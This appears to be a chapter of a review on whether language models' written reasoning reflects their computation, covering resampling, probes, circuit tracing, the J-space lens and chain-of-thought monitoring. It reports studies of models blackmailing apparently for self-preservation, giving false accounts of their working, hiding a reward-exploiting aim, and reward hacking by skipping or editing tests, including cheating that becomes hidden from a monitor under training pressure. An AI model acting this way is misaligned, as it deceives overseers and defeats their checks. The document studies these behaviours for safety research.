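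Advantage and KL importance are both incomplete measures. Du and colleagues object that KL importance doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it, and that it also rises when probability shifts between irrelevant answers. Filtering by meaning doesn't help with steps that the model nearly always writes, because too few completions omit them. In the example of the sum, only about two of 100 completions would omit the step.

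Removing a sentence may also have little effect because the model writes the same thing again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the content stopped reappearing, and counted how many rounds this took. In one scenario, models blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair, seemingly to protect themselves. Across four open models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. A reader would probably have taken the model's statement that its survival comes first as the cause. Self-preservation may still have played a part, because a motive could act through the prompt and the activations even if the model doesn't write it down.

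Macar and colleagues also found that experiments that insert text can underestimate the influence of reasoning. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail barely changed how often it occurred. When the researchers used sentences of similar meaning that the model had produced at that point, blackmail fell by as much as 100 per cent. Some of the difference may come from other content in the model's sentences, since the researchers matched only the general meaning. Still, the small effects in earlier editing experiments are weak evidence that the written reasoning had no influence.

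### What a cue does to the steps

Du and colleagues combined resampling with the hint test. They took 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and readers had clearly decided that they had. The 1.7-billion-parameter model judged each post twice in thinking mode, once unchanged and once with an added remark that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. With the remark, the share of responses containing a consequential step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. It also fell in the 37 cases where the model had sided with the poster even without the remark.

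In one response with the remark, the model wrote that the expert thought the author was not in the wrong, and that the answer would therefore be B. This text would count as reporting the cue in a hint test. Yet the value stayed close to 1 throughout, so no sentence, including that one, changed the likely answer. A text can therefore report the cue that decided the answer even when none of its written steps changes that answer.

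Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can also influence a model's answer through reasoning that does not mention it. Macar and colleagues traced how that influence builds up from sentence to sentence. They used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked one reasoning text that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the same model the opening sentences of that text, and let it finish 100 times. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. Some increase was inevitable because each text ends by arguing for that answer. More informatively, the increase was usually gradual, and the model without the hint did not immediately reject the reasoning.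 The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, was 30 per cent rarer when the model had seen the hint.

These results are compatible because Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt while they resampled. The model could then reach the suggested answer through almost any series of steps, so no single step made a difference. When the cue is removed, the slant in the text still affects the answer, but the effect is spread over many sentences, each of which may look reasonable.

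The same may happen with biases that nobody planted. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B identical CVs under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. The name affected which considerations the model raised, and some considerations, such as the candidate being overqualified, pushed it strongly towards rejection. In the expenses example, a director's rank could work the same way if it made the model more likely to bring up trade fairs.

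### Whether a reader can find the steps that matter

Du and colleagues asked four language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to estimate the advantage of each step. These judges saw the question, the correct answer and the full response. The researchers also trained critics, which are versions of the same four models, on measured values from other responses.

They scored both by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the reader flags. The reader ranks all the steps by estimated importance, and the score is roughly its average precision as it flags more steps from the top of the list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02 because about 2 per cent of steps are consequential. To estimate the best achievable score given the sampling noise in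 the labels, Du and colleagues ranked the steps using half of the completions and scored that ranking against labels from the other half. They call the result the noise ceiling.

The best untrained judge scored 0.065 across all responses, well above chance but about a ninth of the ceiling. The critics did better, mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer.

| Smallest model, thinking mode off | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
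|---|---|---|
| Chance | About 0.02 | About 0.02 |
| Critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5 per cent | 55–60% | 8–16% |

Part of the critics' success on wrong answers may come from recognising the step that states the final answer, which is easy to spot and, in those responses, often the consequential step. The contrast between right and wrong responses also depends on how advantage is defined. When Du and colleagues measured progress towards the correct answer instead of the original one, the critics did at least as well on right responses as on wrong ones, relative to chance, although their scores were even further from the ceiling. Larger critics were hardly better than small ones at predicting progress towards the original answer. Du and colleagues take this as a hint that the text contains little usable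 information about which steps matter in a correct solution.

The text could be accurate even where scores are low, because advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the text does not contain. A reader could understand every step of a proof and still not know that the author had been about to give up at line 12. The experiment is therefore evidence against using a chain of thought to locate the turning points in a computation. It is much weaker evidence about whether a monitor can detect a specific property, such as favouritism.

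People are poor at judging which sentences in a reasoning text affect later ones. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested 80 graduates on texts that two open models wrote while solving simple arithmetic problems. Each of the 50 questions asked which of four earlier sentences would change a later sentence if removed. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. In one text about a man who runs sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed it, though most readers would expect the answer to be the sentence that restates the problem.

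That test is harsh because it counts changes in the next sentence, whether or not the answer changes. Without the remark about breaking the problem down, the model would have begun its next sentence "So first, maybe I should find", and it could easily have reached the same total. The finding shows that readers misjudge what prompts a model's wording, but not that they would misjudge what its answer depends on.

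### Models trained on the wrong working

Resampling studies a finished model. To find out whether the meaning of the written steps is what makes them useful, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on steps that had nothing to do with the problem. The researchers, who include Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, chose a task in which a program can check every step. The model had to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells. Its training examples included the working of A*, a search algorithm that always explores next the cell n with the lowest

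f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Each line of working records a cell that the algorithm adds to its list or finishes with, together with these two costs.

The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some were trained on the solutions alone, others on the correct working followed by the solution, and a third group on working from a different maze, which had the right form but no connection to the problem. The team later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, on 50,000 mazes with the working written out in English. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved.

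| Training text | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, mazes with long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Correct working | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Swapped working | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

For the small model, training on irrelevant working was as useful as training on correct working. On another set of mazes, which were more cave-like, it was much more useful, with 89.1 per cent solved against 56.2 per cent. The models trained on irrelevant working never wrote working that was valid for the maze they were given. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may be what helps, whatever the pattern means. Results from mixed training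 data support this, since accuracy fell when only some of the working was swapped for irrelevant working and recovered when all of it was.

A network that learns to write steps unrelated to its maze is unlikely to store intermediate results in them. It probably finds the path in its activations and benefits from the extra tokens in some other way, much as the small transformers in the earlier experiment benefited from rows of dots.

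The results for Qwen3-8B are less favourable to that reading, although Valmeekam and colleagues call them largely consistent with the others. Swapped working gave no advantage over training on solutions alone, while correct working raised the success rate on mazes with long corridors from 78.2 to 99.3 per cent. The meaning of the steps therefore made a difference in a model already trained on English. The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison, which is that Qwen3-8B may already have been trained on maze problems and needed only to learn the format. But it is closer to the systems that people monitor than a small network with a vocabulary of 944 tokens is.

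Even models trained only on correct working do not always write valid working. The small model in the table wrote valid working for 97.7 per cent of the familiar mazes it solved. For a version trained on fewer mazes, the share fell from 87.9 per cent at familiar levels of difficulty to 51.8 per cent at the hardest levels. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports the same pattern for generated school mathematics problems. Invalid working accompanied 0.5 per cent of correct answers to problems with 15 operations, 7.5 per cent with 20 and 31.6 per cent with 23.

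This may not contradict the argument that harder problems force a model to rely on its text, although it seems to. The hardest problems also lay outside the range that the models had trained on, and the maze checker rejects a whole text for a single wrong operation, which may not have affected the path. A model can depend on most of its working and still get one line wrong. But a correct answer doesn't show that the steps are valid, so they need to be checked before anyone trusts them as a derivation.

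Some steps appear only because the training texts contained them. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, models trained on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem wrote an average of 2.5 unnecessary calculations per problem. Only 40 per cent of their solutions included only what the answer required, compared with 99.9 per cent after training on concise solutions.

Rewarding correct answers did not reliably make the written working more valid. In the model trained on correct working for the cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of solved mazes with valid working fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. For the other type of maze, validity rose slightly. Valmeekam and colleagues argue against relying on such text for safety monitoring and say outside programs should verify the answers instead. A program can check a path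 through a maze, but this approach works much less well for decisions that depend on judgement.

### Cost and variation

Most of these experiments used small open models and mathematics problems, partly because resampling takes so much compute. Resampling each step of a 300-step response 50 times requires 15,000 completions. The blackmail study included larger models, up to DeepSeek-R1, but tested only one kind of scenario. Outsiders can't resample a commercial model this way if the provider releases only summaries, because they need the original text to restart the model from the middle.

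Resampling also depends on the answers varying. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model sometimes failed, and Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B for the CV test because its decisions varied. If the expenses model approved every claim a director submitted, the value would be 1 from the first word, and resampling its responses to those claims would not reveal why.

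## Measurements taken inside the network

Researchers look for an early answer in the activations because resampling cannot show whether a model has already settled on its answer when it starts to write. They can also trace the computation from one internal step to the next and compare it with what the model wrote. Both methods have found text that misrepresents what the network was doing. But whatever researchers recover from the activations is also a proxy, and it can be convincing but wrong.

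### Answers the model has reached but not written

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. A probe predicted the answer from the model's activations up to that point. In forced answering, the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named the option the model seemed to have committed to, or replied "N/A" if there was none. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on questions from a corrected version of MMLU, most of which need only recall, and from GPQA Diamond, most of which need several steps of reasoning.

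On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor could identify the answer only much later. On GPQA, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. To measure this, they compared how fast each method's accuracy rose during a response. A difference near 0 means that the monitor's accuracy rose about as fast as the other method's.

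| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is sharp for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B.

On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of over 90 per cent before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On a question about Python 3, the model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the versions,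 and its text and the probe's prediction switched together.

These results depend on the probe reading an answer that the network has already computed, rather than computing the answer itself. A linear probe, which looks at the activations for a single token, predicted DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers only 32 per cent of the time, barely above chance. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position in the text, and it averaged 88 per cent. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28 per cent. They conclude that the real probe reads out existing information. This control is weak because a probe trained on random labels could not predict real answers to new questions, however much computation it did. Forced answering is better evidence because it uses no probe and the model produces the answer itself.

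Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU and then applied them to GPQA, where the probes' average accuracy was 68 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 51 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. Probes that transfer poorly could miss an early answer that the model already had. But forced answering showed the same contrast between the two sets of questions, and further training on 19 GPQA questions hardly improved the probes, so the difference between the tasks is probably real.

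It is less clear that the extra text is theatre. The models analysed each question step by step because the researchers prompted them to. The researchers also instructed the monitor to treat discussion of the options as neutral and to reply "N/A" when in doubt, which delayed its answers. A person who is 90 per cent sure of an answer may also check the alternatives without pretending to be undecided. Still, a reader would be wrong to take the discussion as a sign that the question is open. In the expenses example, a paragraph weighing up a director's hotel bill would not show that the model had ever been likely to reject the claim.

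Larger models reached their answers earlier. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the probe's average accuracy rose from 55 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 73 per cent at 32 billion. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models mostly depend less on what they write.

The researchers also checked whether expressions of doubt reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. These responses contained 0.020 changes of course per step, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. According to the abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but in these figures they are about half as common in the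 confident responses as in the others. A "Wait" in the text is evidence of real uncertainty, but not proof. It is also a poor guide to when the model's belief shifted. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 changed course about twice as often in the ten-step window after a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times, but the pattern disappeared or reversed on GPQA and changed with the length of the window.

One practical use of the probe is to stop the model once the probe's confidence passes a threshold. With a threshold of 95 per cent on MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97 per cent of its accuracy and wrote 68 per cent fewer tokens. With a threshold of 80 per cent on GPQA, it also kept 97 per cent of its accuracy and wrote half as many tokens. The GPQA result complicates the claim that the model's reasoning on that benchmark is genuine. The early part may well have been necessary, but the model often kept writing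 after its answer could be read from its activations.

### Tracing a written calculation

A probe can detect an answer without showing how the network reached it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to follow the intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports this work, and a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes their method.

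The main obstacle is that a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model, in which 30 million artificial units called features imitate the work of the original neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. People label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

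To trace a prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns into the replacement and add error terms for everything the features don't reproduce. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and represent these contributions as links in a graph whose nodes are the features. They remove the weak links and group similar features by hand.

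For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained one route from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by changing the corresponding features in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

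Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to check a model's written reasoning against the computation behind it. They gave the model problems that required multiplying a number by 5 and rounding down. When the number was the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that the root was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had computed the root. When the number was the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out in its activations, it wrote down a value, but the trace contained no sign of a calculation. When the user added that they had got 4 for the cosine problem by hand, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

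The model can also describe a familiar method that it did not use. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the size of the sum along one pathway and computed the last digit along another. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. The answer was right and the method it described would have worked, so checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the false explanation.

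A reader's comment on Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* likens the backwards calculation to the way the model writes rhymes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the last word of the second line changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In both cases the model had an end point before it wrote the words leading up to it. But a worked calculation, unlike a poem, implies that the result came from the steps.

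These cases go further than the hint tests because they connect a false account to a particular pathway inside the model. They do not show how common such accounts are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, found planned words in about half of the poems, and describe their examples as a biased sample of successes. Because they copied the model's attention patterns, they could not explain why it attended to one part of the text and not another.

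Some of the tests Lindsey and colleagues ran could not have failed. An intervention holds the altered features at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer must match the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as its answer switching from Austin to Sacramento.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared what happened inside two small models as they solved school mathematics problems with and without a chain of thought. They then copied a small set of features from the runs with reasoning into the runs without it. This made the answers significantly more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The result is evidence that the larger model's written steps produced internal changes that affected its answers, but not that the steps described those changes accurately.

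### Attention weights and saliency maps

Attention weights record how strongly a network draws on each word, and many papers presented them as showing which words decided the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this in text classifiers and question-answering systems. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Critics replied that the existence of alternative weights does not prove that the real ones are uninformative. Still, because such alternatives exist, a reader cannot infer from the weights alone which words the answer depended on.

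Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, even though a network with random weights has learnt nothing, so those maps could not have been showing what the trained network had learnt. They looked plausible because they resembled the output of a program that traces the edges in an image. Other methods passed the test. Choosing a method for its clear pictures would have been a form of causal Goodhart, since making a picture clearer does not strengthen its connection with the network's decision.

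### How a reading can score well and still mislead

The same question arises with current tools. Developers try to improve a score for each tool, but none of these scores directly measures what the network uses.

Researchers score a probe by its accuracy on new examples with known labels, but that accuracy does not show whether the network uses the information the probe detects. A probe meant to recognise directors' expense claims might instead have learnt to detect something correlated with rank, such as expensive hotels, and fail on a director who stays somewhere cheap. Testing it on new examples of the same kind would not reveal this error.

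A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector of activations x from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature. The dictionary usually has many more directions than x has numbers, but almost all the strengths are zero for any one input. A common training objective is to minimise

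‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₙ|),

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The features in Lindsey and colleagues' replacement model come from a related method that imitates what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the activations.

A reconstruction may explain most of the variance in a network's activations and still omit the information that determines its answer. Suppose one part of the activations has a variance of 99, another has a variance of 1, and the answer depends only on the second part. An autoencoder that reproduces the first part perfectly and drops the second explains 99 per cent of the variance but loses everything that determines the answer. Researchers can detect this loss by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction and checking whether the network behaves as before. The error terms in circuit tracing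 similarly show how much of a result came from parts of the computation that no feature covers.

The labels on the features need a separate test. Usually, one language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label, and another uses the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Heap and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on transformers with random weights, a check similar to the one Adebayo and colleagues had used with images. The features received scores similar to those from trained transformers. A sensible label may therefore reflect a pattern in the input text, even when the network has learned nothing about that pattern.

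Unlike labels, descriptions in ordinary language can express relationships between concepts. Researchers can insert activations into a prompt so that the model itself describes them, train another model to answer questions about activations, or use a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text and back. They score the answers against known facts about the input. They score the autoencoder by how well it rebuilds the activations, but it could do this even if its text were a code in which words didn't have their ordinary meanings. A model that describes activations can also give correct answers by guessing from context. If it can tell that the input is a hotel bill, it may write that the model under study is comparing the price with the company's limit, even if the activations don't show this.

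The tuned lens's training objective can lead it to hide the intermediate steps that an investigator most wants to see. The lens translates the activations at each layer into likely tokens, and its developers train it to match the model's final output. A translation that jumps straight to the final answer therefore does well on that objective. According to a 2026 Anthropic paper on concepts that models are ready to put into words, the lens tends to do this on prompts whose intermediate steps are unwritten.

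To find out whether the network uses what a reading describes, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Barez and colleagues recommend activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. This kind of test can also mislead, because a strong enough change may push the network into a state it never reaches by itself. Researchers therefore need to compare the change's effect with the effects of other changes of similar size.

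### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies many such tests to one kind of reading, that of concepts a model is ready to put into words but may never write. The "global workspace" in the title refers to a theory of human consciousness that Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits to the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and the biologist Jean-Pierre Changeux. According to the theory, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues investigate whether language models have something that functions similarly, and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

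Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model will write. Let h(ℓ, t) be the vector at layer ℓ and position t. The lens for that layer is

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

taken over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t. The derivative is a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the earlier vector on each number in the final one. Averaging removes effects that belong to a single context and leaves the general tendency of an activation to make the model say a word, now or later. To read a vector h, the researchers calculate

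softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W is the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens. If J(ℓ) leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The lens assigns a direction in the activations to every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation vector, so mixtures of all the directions could describe almost any activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of only a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. They found that about this many directions were meaningfully active at a time.

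When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with one such unwritten step, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

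The lens can also show several steps in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps. The value 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 followed some layers later, and the answer, 49, came last. A chain of thought would probably have contained the same intermediate values, but here they existed only in the activations.

The lens is built from effects on output tokens, so we would expect its directions to influence the output. Gurnee and colleagues needed to rule out that the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8". They found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model was using the concept before it had computed the number.

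They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. They derived a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about it, and split the vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. In one experiment, the model picked an item, such as a sport, before naming it. In the other, it answered questions that required an intermediate step that it didn't write out. The table gives the share of trials in which swapping each part had the intended effect. A swap succeeded in the first experiment if the new item became one of the model's five most likely words, and in the second if the new answer became the most likely one.

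| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Unwritten intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| Directions taken straight from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the J-space part typically contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. An autoencoder could reproduce over 90 per cent of such a vector and still miss the part that determines what the model reports, which is a real case of the problem with reconstruction scores. The last row shows that most of the remainder's influence also passes through the J-space. The researchers scaled all the changes in the naming experiment to the same size, so its figures compare how strongly equal amounts of each part affect the output, not how much each contributes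 at its natural strength.

The model can use the same direction to answer different questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with those of China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked well for countries and badly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens does not capture how the model represents them.

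In another experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work to request them. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted. On a test of whether it would admit to having fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. On a second test, which involved hidden deceptive instructions, suppression reversed only part of the improvement. The improvement therefore depended partly on internal concepts that never appeared in the text.

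### The computation outside the J-space

The J-space explains at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, after correction for what random directions would explain. It also contains little readable content in roughly the first third of the layers, either because the concepts have not formed yet or because the lens cannot detect them so early. The concept vectors show that a component's share of the variance doesn't measure its share of the computation, so Gurnee and colleagues also investigated which tasks a model can do without the J-space.

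Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks. The intervention showed that the model continued the passage without using the label, whereas a reader relying on the lens alone would reasonably have concluded that it used the label every time.

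In other cases the network uses information that the lens does not show at all. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readings. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions. Changing the numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties changed this answer but not where the model broke its lines. The absence of a concept from the J-space is therefore poor evidence that the network isn't using it.

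The researchers also tested a wider range of tasks by suppressing the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Performance barely fell on MMLU, judging the sentiment of a text or finding answers in a passage. The strongest suppression reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unwritten intermediate step, and made summaries, translations and sonnets much worse. Anthropic therefore says that most of what a model does, including fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts, does not involve the J-space.

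The suppression hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. That supports the view that a model can depend on the steps it writes to reach an answer.

The J-space can reveal motives that a model leaves out of its text. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space readings even when the prompt was an ordinary sum, but never in those of a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word in the same activations, so an auditor who relied on it would have seen no sign of the aim.

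The lens also showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a blackmail scenario as artificial. After the researchers suppressed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of responses, down from 71 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The model's awareness of the test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, although in most runs it still refused for ethical reasons.

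Gurnee and colleagues do not consider monitoring the J-space sufficient. The lens covers only concepts named by a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a list containing "director", "limit" and "approve" would not show whether the expenses model was applying the limit to a director or making an exception. Some lists make no sense. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

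The more serious limitation, which follows from the experiments on language and line breaks, is that a model may not need the J-space for behaviour that training has made routine. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this could include misaligned behaviour. If the expenses model has approved directors' claims often enough during training, it may favour them as automatically as it continues a passage in Spanish. The directors' rank might then appear in neither its chain of thought nor the J-space. Internal readings can also become less reliable when developers train a model against them.

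## Training experiments that reward or penalise the readable state

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first measured how much a model's chain of thought helped a monitor detect cheating. They then trained a model against that monitor, which put its chain of thought under direct optimisation pressure, and compared the result with a model trained without that pressure.

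### What the text revealed before anyone trained on it

The experiment used coding tasks in which a model edits a small collection of program files until they pass a set of unit tests, short programs that each check whether one piece of code gives the expected result. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that works. A model that passes them by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the work is reward hacking.

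The model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and was the company's most capable at the time. During training it learned two hacks that worked in almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Both quickly became common, until the team fixed the flaws that allowed them. The researchers compared two monitors that both used GPT-4o, a weaker model, with the same instructions. One received only the agent's actions and final output, while the other also received its chain of thought.

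| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks together | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, output and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Access to the chain of thought cut the share of missed hacks from 40 to 5 per cent. The precision figures are rough because the researchers scored the monitors with a simple text search that detected only these two hacks. The monitors looked for any misbehaviour, so a correct alarm about any other hack counted as an error.

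The 95 per cent figure also covers two hacks that people already knew about. Baker and colleagues noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor flagged them, but the monitor flagged the skipped tests first. It also flagged rarer hacks that worked only on particular tasks, such as reading the expected answers from the test files. The team found few hacks that the monitor had missed, but had not searched for them systematically.

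### What happened when the monitor's verdict entered the reward

For the training experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less capable model and made cheating easy to recognise. The agent could edit the tests, although it had been told not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed at least one of the restored originals. This count is a lower bound, since an agent could cheat in other ways. The monitor now read only the chain of thought, so that any change in its performance would come from changes in that text.

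The first agent received reward only for passing the tests. It cheated more and more often, and about halfway through training the monitor caught almost all of the cheating. The agent had begun to write more openly about what it was doing, which made the cheating easier for the same monitor to catch. In this case, training on outcomes alone made the text more monitorable.

The second agent earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. It wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first agent. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share the monitor caught fell almost to zero. Its text read like ordinary work on the problem, but it then changed a test to make it pass. The first agent had the same training without the penalty, so the difference in detection must be divergence under pressure rather than an initial mismatch.

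The researchers also used the monitor as a filter, letting an agent produce up to 32 solutions and accepting the first that raised no alarm. Early in training, the penalised agent got more genuine solutions through the filter than the unpenalised agent did, without getting more cheating ones through. Baker and colleagues call this a strict improvement. About a quarter of the way through training, the rate of accepted cheating began to rise quickly for the penalised agent but stayed low for the unpenalised one. Midway through, the penalised agent always produced a solution that the filter accepted within 32 attempts, while the unpenalised agent often failed to because it cheated so often and admitted it.

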